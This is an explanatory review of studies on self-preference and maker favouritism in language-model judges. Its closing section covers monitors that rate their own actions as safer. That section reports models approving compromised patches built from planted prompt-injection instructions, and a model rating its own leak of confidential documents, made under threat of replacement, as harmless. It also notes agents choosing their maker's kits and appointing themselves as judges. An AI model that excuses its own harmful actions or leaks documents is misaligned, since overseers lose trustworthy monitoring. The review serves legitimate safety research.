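A judge could favour its own text without any idea of who wrote it. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges favour text they find familiar, which they measured by perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the text before it. For an answer of N tokens,

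perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p(token given the preceding text))

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, and if it gives every token 1/2, the perplexity is 2. Lower perplexity means the text was more predictable to the model. A model writes by choosing tokens to which it assigns high probability, so its own answers should have low perplexity for it, and Wataoka and colleagues confirmed that they did.

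They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. For each pair of answers, they calculated the difference in perplexity for a judge, then grouped pairs with similar differences and compared the judge's choices with people's. Four of the six judges reacted more strongly to perplexity than people did. At a given difference in perplexity, these four judges chose an answer about equally often whether or not they had written it, which is good evidence that authorship did not affect their choices.

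The perplexity test is weaker evidence about what causes self-preference. It left out GPT-4, the judge with the most self-preference in the study, because GPT-4's token probabilities were unavailable. Of the four judges that reacted strongly to perplexity, only Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B had shown much self-preference. If familiarity were enough to cause self-preference, the other two should have shown it as well.

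Wataoka and colleagues repeated part of the analysis with newer Llama models, which also reacted to perplexity more than people did. There were no human verdicts on those models' own answers, so the repeat could not test whether authorship mattered. The researchers also suggest that a judge finds text unpredictable when it comes from a field the judge does not fully understand. A low rating might then reflect the judge's uncertainty about the content rather than unfamiliar wording.

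### Shared taste

A model that judges by the same standards it writes by will prefer its own answers, whether or not it recognises them. Similarly, a cook who likes salty food will salt the soup and then prefer it in a blind tasting.

Wataoka and colleagues give an example in which a user asks for a list of "the blue items". GPT-4's answer starts with a disclaimer that it is a language model and cannot see physical objects, then lists some common blue things. GPT-3.5 just gives a list. GPT-3.5 and the human rater judged the plain list better, while GPT-4 preferred its own answer. If GPT-4 favors stating limitations first, that would explain both its answer and its verdict. The researchers found that GPT-4's self-preference often involved differences like this one rather than clear factual errors. They suggest that advanced models may choose between answers of similar quality by how well each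 fits the model's own policies.

Taste can also explain why two models' preferences for their own summaries add up to more than 1. Suppose one model favors detail and the other favors brevity. If each prefers its own summary 60% of the time, the sum is 1.2, even though neither can identify who wrote which summary.

Whether this kind of taste is a bias depends on whether the judge's standard is good. If people reading a list of blue items don't want a disclaimer, GPT-4's verdict is wrong, and GPT-4 will make the same mistake with any author who includes one. This could be a preference for a certain kind of answer, but it isn't a preference for answers because GPT-4 wrote them.

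Part of this taste may be for how an answer is written and part for what it says. Chen and colleagues tried to remove the first part by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same "attractive" style. Their DBG score compares a judge's verdicts with those of a panel of outside models, and they took DeepSeek-V3 off the panel for this test. The score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points for the Llama 3.1 8B base model, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant, and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the 70B base model.

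More than half of the measured self-preference therefore depended on how the answers were written. The rewriting kept the content almost the same, so taste in content cannot explain the part that disappeared. Style, recognition and familiarity all can, because rewriting removes the features they rely on. The remaining 7.2 points could reflect taste in content, or guessing by a weak judge.

Chen and colleagues also found that self-preference fell when they trained two different models on the same data. Taste would explain this, since the same training should give the models more similar standards. So would style, since the training should also make the models write more alike, and each would then have more trouble recognising its own answers.

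Self-preference may not require a model to have an identity. In the comparison with models of similar size, the Llama 3.1 8B base model had a DBG score of 25.6 points, while the version trained as an assistant scored 0.2. If self-preference came from learning to be a particular assistant, it should have been stronger after that training. However, a base model is also a worse judge, and random guessing can produce a high DBG score.

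### Length, perplexity and recognition in wrong verdicts

Pombal and colleagues tested several explanations on the same verdicts. Their leniency ratio is above 1 when a judge overlooks its own failures more often than those of unrelated models. They recalculated it for outputs of similar length, outputs with similar perplexity, and outputs that the judge did or did not recognise as its own. The length analysis covers all twelve judges, and the others cover the nine with open weights.

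| Outputs compared | Code tests (LiveCodeBench) | Following instructions (IFEval) | Medical answers (HealthBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest quarter | 0.90 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| Longest quarter | 5.32 | 1.02 | 1.10 |
| Lowest-perplexity quarter | 1.48 | 0.94 | 1.03 |
| Own outputs that the judge recognised | 1.88 | 1.16 | 1.01 |
| Own outputs that it did not recognise | 0.72 | 1.09 | 0.78 |

Length made a large difference for code. Judges were not lenient towards their own shortest programs, but the ratio was above 5 for their longest. Errors are probably harder to find in a long program, which leaves a judge more room to assume the program is correct. Length made little difference to the ratio for medical answers, and the ratio did not rise steadily with length for instruction-following.

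If familiarity were the whole explanation, the ratio should fall to 1 when a judge's own outputs and other models' outputs have similar perplexity. It stayed at 1.48 for code, with a margin of error from 1.10 to 2.61, and was barely above 1 for medical answers. For instruction-following it was 0.94, but the margin of error included 1. The perplexity match was rough, since a quarter of all outputs is a broad group and a judge's own outputs may still be the most predictable in it. The higher-perplexity groups contained too few of the judges' own outputs to compare reliably. The code result therefore weakens the familiarity explanation but doesn't rule it out.

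The sharpest contrast was between code that judges recognised as their own and code of theirs that they did not recognise. They were much more lenient towards the recognised code than towards unrelated models' code, and stricter towards the rest. We would expect this if recognition caused the leniency, but the researchers did not control which outputs a judge recognised. A judge that mistakes a faulty program for a correct one may, for that reason, be more willing both to say it wrote the program and to pass it. For medical answers, judges were no more lenient towards the outputs they recognised than towards unrelated models' outputs. For instruction-following, the leniency ratios for recognised and unrecognised outputs were too close to tell apart.

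### A task with no writing in it

Chae and colleagues removed writing style from their story experiment by having ten models pick elements from a shared list. The models then scored the selections blind, from 1 to 7, on originality, coherence, how much the elements depended on one another, and whether they made a story worth telling. Each model scored every selection three times, with the elements in a different order each time.

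The near-zero average self-preference of +0.003 points depended on leaving out two judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3. With them included, the average was +0.181 points. On every criterion, each of these two judges gave one of two neighbouring scores at least 81% of the time.

A judge that barely distinguishes between selections can look biased in this analysis. Suppose other judges give a model's selections 4 on average and all other selections 5, while the model itself gives everything 5.5. The model has not favoured its own selections, but the analysis counts its scores as self-preference because it did not rate them a point lower than the rest, as the other judges did.

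Removing judges after seeing their scores could bias the result, so the researchers also analysed all ten judges while allowing each to have a different degree of self-preference. The average was again +0.181, but with a margin of error from −0.08 to +0.44, so it was not clearly different from zero. Self-preference varied between judges, with a standard deviation of 0.41 points. Blind self-preference therefore disappeared as a general tendency, but some judges may still have it.

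Chae and colleagues see this as evidence against familiarity, because a judge's own selections should still have been the most familiar to it. But the judge had not written any of the sentences, so the ones it selected did not necessarily have lower perplexity for it.

The result also suggests that taste in content does not always lead to self-preference. Each model had chosen the elements it considered most useful for a story, so it should have liked its own choices if it scored them by the same standard. But the test was not very sensitive, partly because some models hardly had a consistent taste. Two selections by GPT-5.5 shared roughly 11 of their 20 elements, while two by Mistral Large 3 shared fewer than 3, and chance alone would give 2 (counts derived from the paper's overlap scores). The judges also scored the selections on four set criteria, which may differ from the standard they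 used when choosing.

Recognition is harder to assess. A simple classifier could often identify which model had made a selection, but the models themselves may not have been able to. Chae and colleagues think the signal may have been too weak for a judge to notice. If so, the lack of self-preference is consistent with both the recognition explanation and the explanations based on style.

### Adding the label "your own selection"

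In their second experiment, Chae and colleagues told the judges who had made each selection, but half of these labels were false. For each judge, they found 40 pairs of selections, one by the judge and one by another model. The judge's blind scores for the two differed by at most 0.25 points overall and 1 point on any criterion. The judge then saw each selection separately, sometimes described as "your own selection" and sometimes as the work of "another language model". The prompts named no model or company, so reputation could not affect the result.

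| Who had made the selection | Average score when labelled "your own selection" | Average score when labelled "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by about 0.43 points, while who had actually made the selection made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own than to those labelled as another model's. Compared with their blind scores, six judges raised the selections labelled as their own and lowered those labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised the selections labelled as their own but didn't reliably lower the others. GPT-5.5 lowered selections labelled "another language model" by 0.34 points and didn't raise those labelled as its own. Llama 4 Maverick lowered both, but lowered those labelled as another model's more.

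Since the selections stayed the same, the label must have caused the change. It is less clear why. The judge read in the prompt that it had earlier picked these elements as the most useful ones for a story. It could reasonably take this as evidence that the selection was good by its own standards, in which case its taste would be affecting the verdict through the label. GPT-5.5's verdicts suggest instead that it has a low opinion of work by other language models. The experiment had no label for a human author, so it cannot show whether GPT-5.5 would mark down anyone else's work or only another model's.

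Chae and colleagues repeated the labelled experiment with 90 research proposals written by the same ten models. Another model first rewrote the proposals in a common style. On a ten-point scale, the label "your own" raised the overall score by 0.20 points, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. A preference for its own proposals would not by itself explain why the judge rated them less feasible. The label may have changed what the judge expected, for instance that its own ideas would be bold but hard to carry out.

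In an earlier experiment, Panickssery and colleagues swapped the labels on news summaries. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched their preference to the summary falsely labelled as their own, but only on the XSUM dataset. The labels made no clear difference on the other dataset or for Llama 2. A conversation can also imply authorship without a label if an action appears in the model's own earlier turn, as it does for some monitors.

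### Telling a Claude model that Claude wrote the transcript

Anthropic uses Claude models to review transcripts of what other Claude models did. These reviews would be less reliable if the reviewing model treated a transcript more leniently because it came from Claude. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report published with that model, describes a test for this leniency.

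A small, weaker Claude model that was not one of the graders generated all the transcripts of an agent at work. In some, the agent did something unacceptable, such as giving itself more permissions or misleading the user. The grader scored how safe the behaviour was on a ten-point scale, and its prompt attributed the transcript either to Claude or to another leading model. The experiment measured how much more lenient the grader was when the prompt named Claude. No grader was scoring its own work, so recognition could not explain a difference in scores between the two labels.

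Claude Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism, especially when the system prompt (the standing instructions given before a conversation) identified it as Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed noticeable favouritism in three of the four versions of the test. The effect was below 0.2 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and below 0.1 and not significantly different from zero for an earlier version of Mythos Preview. Anthropic repeated the evaluation for later models in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

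These effects are small next to those in the story experiment, where the label moved scores by 0.43 points on a shorter scale. The type of task may explain part of the difference. A transcript usually shows whether an agent gave itself extra permissions, while the quality of a set of story elements is largely a matter of opinion, so a judge scoring stories has less to rely on besides the label. A study described in *The Quiet Bundling* gives some support for this. Two coding agents, Claude and OpenAI's Codex, graded 25 pieces of Python code with randomly assigned authors, and there was no meaningful evidence that they gave higher grades to code attributed to their own company. But the label in that study named a product, and the label in Anthropic's test named Claude, so neither test told the judge directly that the work was its own. This difference in wording could matter as much as the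 difference in task.

A grader that ignores the label can still favour models like itself. Anthropic acknowledges this for a different test in the same report, in which Opus 4.6 scored how well models followed Anthropic's written principles for Claude. A model that reasons about situations the way its grader does may score highly for that reason alone. This is the taste explanation, and it cannot be detected by changing the name on the transcript.

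### Which explanations involve identity

Familiarity, style and taste concern only the text, so a judge affected by them would give the same advantage to any author who produced the same answer. The label "yours" concerns identity, because it changes the verdict when the text stays the same. Recognition involves both, since the judge would work out from the text who wrote the answer and then favour it for that reason.

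In blind tests, there is stronger evidence that judges react to the text than that they react to who wrote it. Rewriting answers removed much of the self-preference in the models Chen and colleagues tested, and the average effect was close to zero in the story experiment, where the models had written nothing. Recognition remains a possible explanation, particularly for code, but no experiment here changed a judge's ability to recognise its own work without also changing the text or training the judge to point to its own answer.

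Identity clearly matters when a selection is labelled as the judge's own, at least for judgements that are largely a matter of opinion. But the judge may treat the label "your own selection" as information about quality. Researchers could test this by telling the judge that it had made the selection at random. If the label still raised the score, the judge's earlier opinion could not explain the increase, and favouritism towards its own work would become a more likely explanation.

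## Testing for favour towards related models and the judge's own maker

Developers can avoid having a model grade itself by using another model from the same company as the judge. Whether this helps depends on what the judge favours. If it favours a style or standard, it should also favour similar writing from any company's model. If it favours its maker, it should give higher scores to answers labelled with the company's name, and might also judge the company's products and reputation more favourably.

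As in the best tests for "self", the test should keep the answers the same and switch the judge from a related model to an unrelated one.

### Students of the judge

Models can become related through training data. Developers often train a small "student" model on answers that a stronger model wrote. If the stronger model later judges the student, it may recognise its own tastes in the student's answers, at least in the sense of rewarding them. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, use the title phrase for the resulting rise in the student's score. They define three ways in which the judge can be related to the model that wrote the training data:

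- **Same model:** one model does both jobs.
- **Inheritance:** developers made one model from the other, either by training it further or by training a new model on its outputs.
- **Same family:** the two models share an architecture and much of their pretraining data, like two versions of GPT.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, and did the same with Qwen2.5 14B. They used versions that had only been pretrained, because an assistant version might already have learned from another model's answers. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then compared the trained copies' answers in pairs on the benchmarks Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

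Let W(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of model i, and let A(i) be the average of W(i, i) and W(i, j). The preference leakage score for models i and j is

score = ½ × [(W(i, i) − A(i)) / A(i) + (W(j, j) − A(j)) / A(j)]

Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a 60% win rate against Gemini's student, while Gemini gives the same student 45%. The average is 52.5%, and GPT-4o's figure is 14.3% above it. Gemini's student therefore gets 55% from Gemini and 40% from GPT-4o, so Gemini's figure is 15.8% above the average of 47.5%. The score is the mean of 14.3% and 15.8%, or about 15%. When the students are evenly matched, the score is roughly the gap, in percentage points, between the win rates the two judges give the same student.

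With Mistral students, the score was 23.6% for the pair GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. Qwen students gave the same pattern. Both high-scoring pairs include Gemini, so perhaps GPT-4o and Llama have similar tastes and Gemini's differ. A high score shows that two judges disagree in favour of their own students, but not which judge is wrong.

Li and colleagues then varied the relationship, using Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair.

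| Relation of the judge to the model that wrote the training data | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

In the inheritance tests, a student trained on the judge's answers wrote the training data for a second student. The judge favoured this second student almost as much as the first. The effect was much smaller within a family, and nearly disappeared when the judges were the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. But those two are also weaker judges, and frequent guessing pushes win rates towards 50%, which can hide a disagreement.

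The judges do not seem to have recognised their own students' answers. When Li and colleagues asked them to identify those answers, their accuracy was between 30% and 53%, no better than guessing. A small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82.4% of the time, so the answers did carry traces of their source. Rewriting the answers to remove those traces reduced the favouritism. In a repeat with Gemini 2.0 as the judge model, removing style cut the score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing format cut it to 9.8%.

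Quality is reasonably well controlled here, since both judges compare the same answers. A careless judge could produce a positive score only if its own student was the weaker one. The direction of the effect also held for two kinds of student and two benchmarks, though not for every pair of judges. The result therefore passes the first two checks and part of the fourth, stability, but fails the third because the favour depends heavily on style. Li and colleagues also tried a debiasing prompt on GPT-4, with human verdicts as the standard, and the errors in favour of its students did not fall (18.3 with the prompt, 17.8 without). This persistence against instructions is little evidence about a preference if the judge cannot tell which answers come from its students.

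### Favour within a family

Measuring family bias by how much more often a judge supports its own family than other families can confuse bias with answer quality. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four families of open-weight models on 194 prompts, with no judge grading its own answers. The Qwen judge supported its own family 16 percentage points more often than other families, while the Yi judge did not support its own family more often. However, Qwen models had written the best answers and Yi models the worst.

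Comparing different judges on the same family's answers removes this problem. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 62.0% support, against 54.4% from the other three judges. The Yi judge gave Yi answers 49.7%, against 42.1% from the other three. Both families therefore gained 7.6 points from their own judge, while Gemma gained 8.4 and Llama 3.4.

Adding human verdicts on a subset of the answers did not reduce the effect, although the two annotators agreed with each other on only two-thirds of the pairs. The effect averaged 6.7 points in the main test and changed little with a neutral system prompt (6.3) or in a repeat with smaller judges at higher numerical precision (6.6). It fell to 3.7 when Awuni and colleagues left out the Qwen judge, so the average depends a good deal on one model family.

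Much of this favour was associated with familiar wording. Judges found their relatives' answers about twice as predictable per token as other answers, and controlling for predictability reduced the coefficient for belonging to the same family by 61%. This does not prove that familiarity caused the favour, because a judge may find an answer predictable for the same reason that it finds it good. The study passes the first two checks and much of the fourth, but leaves the third unresolved. It did not test the fifth, because the judges were not told to ignore family.

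In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, judges also ranked answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher than outside judges did, close to the 1.22 places for their own answers. But the family average includes each judge's rankings of its own answers, and Ansari and colleagues could not separate favour towards related models from favour towards the judge itself.

*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) separates self-preference from family bias. Its regression predicts a judge's score from human ratings of the same answer, with one extra term for the judge's own answers and another for its relatives' answers. It also accounts for how strict or lenient each judge is in general. On more than 5,000 answers from nine models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured both their own answers and their relatives'. At least for those judges, then, family bias exists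 in addition to self-preference. Like the other blind comparisons, this does not show whether the judges favoured the family itself or its writing style.

### Image captions and families that do not favour each other

Shared parts and training data may matter more than shared ownership. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, studied judges that can read images. Twelve models each captioned 4,500 images, then each scored all 54,000 captions, once with human captions for reference and once without, which produced 1.29 million scores.

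The Philautia-Eval method starts with a grid of the average score each judge gave each caption writer. It standardises each judge's scores, so that strict and lenient judges have the same average and spread. It then standardises the scores each writer received, which removes the effect of the general quality of that writer's captions. A positive number means a judge rated a writer higher than the other judges did.

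All twelve models had positive numbers for their own captions. InternVL2.5 had the highest, at 3.02. The maximum with twelve judges is about 3.3, so InternVL2.5 must have been almost the only judge to rate its captions so highly. However, the number is in standard deviations of the judges' disagreement, so a small difference in actual scores could produce it if the other judges nearly agreed.

The evidence for families was mixed:

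- Four models in the study were built on Qwen, including Molmo, which comes from a different developer. Nine of their twelve ratings of one another were positive, and three were not. If each rating were a coin toss, nine or more would be positive about 7% of the time.
- LLaVA-1.5 favoured two of its successors, with scores of 1.40 and 1.30. Both successors reuse material from earlier LLaVA models.
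- GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 strongly favoured each other, although they come from different companies.

Loyalty to the maker would not explain the last result. Similar training data might, but Koyama and colleagues could not check this because the companies have not published the details. The method controls for quality as rated by the twelve judges, without human ratings of these captions. The results therefore support a bias that passes the first check and part of the second. Using two scoring formats is a limited test of stability, and many of the self-preference scores changed substantially between them.

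Some smaller comparisons found hardly any family bias. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges gave their relatives win rates 3.8 and 2.6 points higher than other judges did, but a Qwen judge gave its relatives a win rate 2.8 points lower. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports no consistent family advantage with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 as judges. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), DeepSeek v3.2 scored every family about 0.12 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash did, with no detectable extra for DeepSeek R1. These comparisons were side checks in papers about other subjects and could have missed a small effect.

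### Résumés: its own writing, or any model's writing?

A judge that prefers its own text to a person's may favour text written by language models in general. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang took 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were widely used. They had several models write a new opening summary for each résumé, leaving the rest unchanged. Each model then compared its own summary with the person's and chose the stronger candidate.

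The reported gap is the share of choices for the model's own summary minus the share for the human-written one. After adjustment for features such as length, tone, grammar and overlap with the rest of the résumé, the gap was between 67 and 82 percentage points for the larger commercial and open models. GPT-4o had the largest gap, 82 points, which means it would choose its own summary about 91 times in 100.

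The adjustment controls for quality only roughly, because it uses measurable features of the text rather than a judgment of which summary is better. Human annotators made that judgment for some pairs, and GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B tended to choose their own summary even when the annotators preferred the human-written one. The gap was also large when the models had only polished the human summary, at 49 points for GPT-4o and 64 for DeepSeek-V3.

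Comparisons between models gave very different results. With the same adjustment, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over GPT-4o's by 12 points and over Llama's by 15.5. GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek's summaries over its own by 18 points, and Llama had little preference either way. None of these models showed statistically significant self-preference when the annotators' choices were the standard. Most of the effect against human writers could therefore be a preference for the polished style that language models share.

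Xu and colleagues nevertheless suspected self-recognition and tried two interventions aimed at it. In the first, they told the judge to focus on the résumé's content and not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI wrote it. In the second, they took a majority vote among the judge and two small Llama models that had little self-preference.

| Judge | Gap before | With the instruction | With the vote |
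|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 points | 61 points | 30 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 points | 30 points | 23 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 points | 60 points | 29 points |

The vote had the larger effect, but this is weak evidence about recognition. If the two small models voted at random, they would agree with each other half the time and decide the result whatever the judge chose. That alone would cut a gap of 82 points to 41. The instruction is more informative, especially for Llama, but it also told the judge to focus on content, so it could have worked by making style matter less.

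The effect matters even if the judge doesn't know who wrote each summary. In simulated hiring rounds for 24 occupations, candidates whose summaries came from the judge were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than those with human-written summaries. The study comes closest to passing the fifth of the five checks, because a large gap remained for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 despite the instruction. It does not strictly pass the first, because the wording changed along with the author, and it only partly controls for quality. The results between models count against the third, that the favour is aimed at the judge's own identity. These results were also less stable. Llama's near-zero result against GPT-4o became a 33-point preference for its own text when the models only revised the summaries.

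### The maker's name and reputation

Changing the name while keeping the text fixed gives a direct test of favour towards the maker. Ansari and colleagues repeated 200 of their medical questions with the name of the model shown beside every answer. Self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15, whereas it should have risen if the judges favoured their own names. Some judges may not have recognised their own product names, but the result shows that hiding names would have removed almost none of the bias here.

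*Value Leakage* (2026) reports another test, which varied the company tagged in a social media post about whether language models would lead to AGI (AI with broadly human-level abilities). Claude Opus 4.7 gave a probability about 3.2% higher when the post tagged Anthropic, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave one about 3.9% lower when it tagged Google. GPT-5.5 did not change its forecast when the post tagged OpenAI. The Claude and Gemini shifts pass the first check, but in opposite directions, and a forecast about AGI is only indirectly a judgement of the company.

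Models seem to protect their makers' reputations in some cases. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 prompt templates. In the preregistered analysis, models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI described their own company's controversies more favourably than other companies'. The study found no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. On a scale where 1 means complete favour towards the maker and complete hostility towards everyone else, xAI's models scored 0.15.

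All the models discussed the same stories, so the comparison can adjust for some models being more lenient and some stories being milder than others. The range of templates also makes this better evidence of stability than most judge studies. But there is no independent verdict on how harshly each story deserved to be treated, and a model may know more about its own company's side of a dispute. Finke and Casper leave open whether developers trained for this behaviour, caused it by accident, or made no particular choice that caused it. The study found evidence of favour towards a company in four cases, but it doesn't show that the favour would persist if the models were told to be impartial.

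### Choosing the maker's products

Coding agents also choose which company's services a program will use. A model may choose its maker's service because it favours the maker, because its training data included more of that service's documentation, or because the service is so widely used that any model might choose it.

Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, controlled for the services' popularity by comparing ten models with three from companies with no stake in the services tested. If a Google model chooses Google's service 50% of the time and the outside models do so 35% of the time, the excess is 15 percentage points. Across 20 programming scenarios, six of the ten models had a significant excess, up to 18.8 points. The excess reached 39.2 points when models worked as agents and wrote a whole repository.

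The comparison does not rule out familiarity with documentation as an explanation, because a company may train its model on more of its own manuals than other companies do. Some of Catal and colleagues' prompts showed documentation for every option, which should narrow this difference, but their overall figures for direct coding also include prompts without documentation.

*The Quiet Bundling* gives stronger evidence on this point because it includes a test of the same model in two settings. The study covered Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.3 in Codex. Each product has a wrapper, which is software that gives the model instructions and tools. The agents had three roles:

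- **Reviewing code.** This is the labelling test described earlier, which found no meaningful favour towards the agent's own company. Both agents gave somewhat higher grades to code labelled as human.
- **Choosing a software kit.** Each agent added an AI feature to 25 programs, and had to choose a company's kit for calling its models. With a free choice, Claude chose Anthropic's kit more than 80% of the time and Codex almost always chose OpenAI's. In a second condition the prompt listed both kits with identical descriptions. In a third it described the rival's kit as faster and better documented, with invented benchmark figures. Codex then mostly switched to the rival, but Claude still chose Anthropic's kit 88% of the time.
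- **Designing an evaluation.** Each agent appointed judges in 30 scenarios, such as certifying an election. The prompt gave no list of models, gave a neutral list, recommended the main rival or recommended Gemini. Without a list, both agents nearly always appointed their own model. Codex tended to follow a recommendation, while Claude appointed itself 92% of the time even when the prompt recommended its rival.

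*The Quiet Bundling* also reports the same tests on Opus 4.6 without the Claude Code wrapper. When the prompt favoured the rival, the model chose Anthropic's kit 16% of the time, compared with 88% with the wrapper, and appointed itself 7% of the time, compared with 92%. The model's knowledge of Anthropic's documentation was the same in both settings, so it cannot explain the difference. The wrapper included a description of a tool for working with Anthropic's kit, and in one run the model's written reasoning cited that description as a reason to use it.

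Random labels controlled for quality in the code-review test, but the other two tests had no independent verdict on which kit or judge was best. Claude's choices in Claude Code persisted despite a contrary recommendation, but this may not count as a pass on the fifth check because the recommendation rested on invented figures, which the model questioned in its reasoning during that run. The choices also reversed without the wrapper, so they are not a stable preference of the underlying model. They may still be a stable tendency of Claude Code, and someone who asks it to set up an evaluation gets the model and the wrapper together.

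## Testing a monitor on actions it has just taken

A judge can learn who did the work from a label like "your own selection", but a deployed monitor often gets this information from the layout of the conversation. For example, a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug, the agent writes a patch (a change to the code), and an automated script then prompts the same agent to say whether the patch is safe to merge. The patch needs no label because it appears in the agent's own turn, its side of the conversation. A follow-up question is simple for developers to set up, and it costs less because the model can reuse its processing of the conversation so far.

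Khullar and colleagues found that this layout can lead a monitor to rate an action as safer or more correct, an effect they call self-attribution bias.

### The same action in three places

They compared three placements:

- **Same turn:** the model writes a patch and rates it within one response.
- **Previous turn:** the patch is in an earlier turn of the model's, and a user then asks for a rating.
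- **Fresh context:** in a new conversation, a user presents the patch and asks for a rating. This is the baseline.

Suppose a monitor rates a patch 4 out of 10 for correctness when it sees the patch in a fresh context, and 7 when the same patch appears in its own previous turn. The verdict shift is 3 points, and neither style nor quality can explain it, because the patch is the same.

Khullar and colleagues also varied who had produced the action. In on-policy tests, the model rated its own actions. In off-policy tests, it rated another model's or a person's, which the researchers could insert into the conversation as if the model had produced them. They used four main settings:

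| Setting | Who produced the action | What the model rated |
|---|---|---|
| Issues from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems with tests | The model itself or another model | Correctness of the patch |
| The same issues, with malicious instructions planted in code comments | The model itself or another model | Security risk of the patch, or whether to approve it |
| A simulated company inbox, where an assistant threatened with replacement can leak documents | The model itself | Risk of the disclosure |
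| 200 computer-use scenarios, half of them phishing or scam emails | The researchers supplied fixed actions | Risk of the action |

The study covered ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, ranging from Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5. For the correctness test, Khullar and colleagues chose issues that a weaker Llama model had failed to solve, to get enough faulty patches. They used the SWE-bench tests to determine the true label for each patch. For the test with planted instructions, they kept only patches that had followed the instructions, so every patch contained a known kind of vulnerability.

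### Faulty patches gain the most

The main measure for correctness is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(passing patch scores higher) + ½ × P(tie)

A monitor that scores patches at random gets an AUROC of 0.5, and one that always scores passing patches above failing ones gets 1. GPT-5 got 0.99 when it rated its own patches in a fresh context, 0.92 when it had written the patch in the previous turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. Out of 100 pairs of one passing and one failing patch, it would put about 1 in the wrong order in the first case, 8 in the second and 11 in the third.

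The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would not have changed if every patch had gained two points. It fell because failing patches gained more than passing ones, which is especially bad for a monitor that has to catch failures. Part of the reason may be that passing patches already had high scores and could not rise much further.

These figures warrant some caution because 0.99 is very high for a model that reads code without running it. A commenter on the online post by Khullar and colleagues also noticed that nearly all the other models scored GPT-5's patches lower than those of the much smaller GPT-5-nano. This raises doubts about how well the scores reflect differences in quality between the models that wrote the patches, although the comparison between placements does not depend on those differences.

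In the test with planted instructions, a monitor became five times as likely to approve a compromised patch, which led to a decision to merge the code.

The largest individual changes in score came from the company inbox. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a real disclosure of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when it had made the disclosure itself. These reversals were infrequent, but reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer, so random variation in the scores does not explain them well.

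In the computer-use tests, some models refused to accept that they had taken the harmful action, or replaced it with a safer one. Khullar and colleagues left those cases out, so their results cover only cases where the model accepted the action as its own, and could overstate how often such a monitor would fail overall.

Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the compromised patches, and found no consistent effect on its bias. Longer reasoning did weaken the bias in some cases. They suggest this is because it makes the conversation less like the one in which the model wrote the patch.

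### Own work and own turn together

Several further tests help narrow down the cause. In the first, Khullar and colleagues kept insecure patches in a fresh context and changed only whether the prompt attributed them to the model itself, to another model or to nobody. Each model's average risk scores were typically within half a point of one another on the ten-point scale. Moving the patch into the model's own turn lowered the scores well below that range.

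They also had models rate one another's patches. In a fresh context, models were hardly more lenient towards their own code than towards other models' code. When the patch appeared in the previous turn, scores rose mainly if the rater had also written it.

| Patch written by | In a fresh context | In the rater's own turn |
|---|---|---|
| The rater | Little or no extra leniency | Clearly more lenient |
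| Another model | Baseline | Often little change |

For code, then, the bias mostly requires both that the model wrote the patch and that the patch appears in the model's own turn. A harsher baseline prompt cannot explain this, because it would also have affected other models' patches. Nor can a general preference for the model's own style, which should also have appeared in a fresh context.

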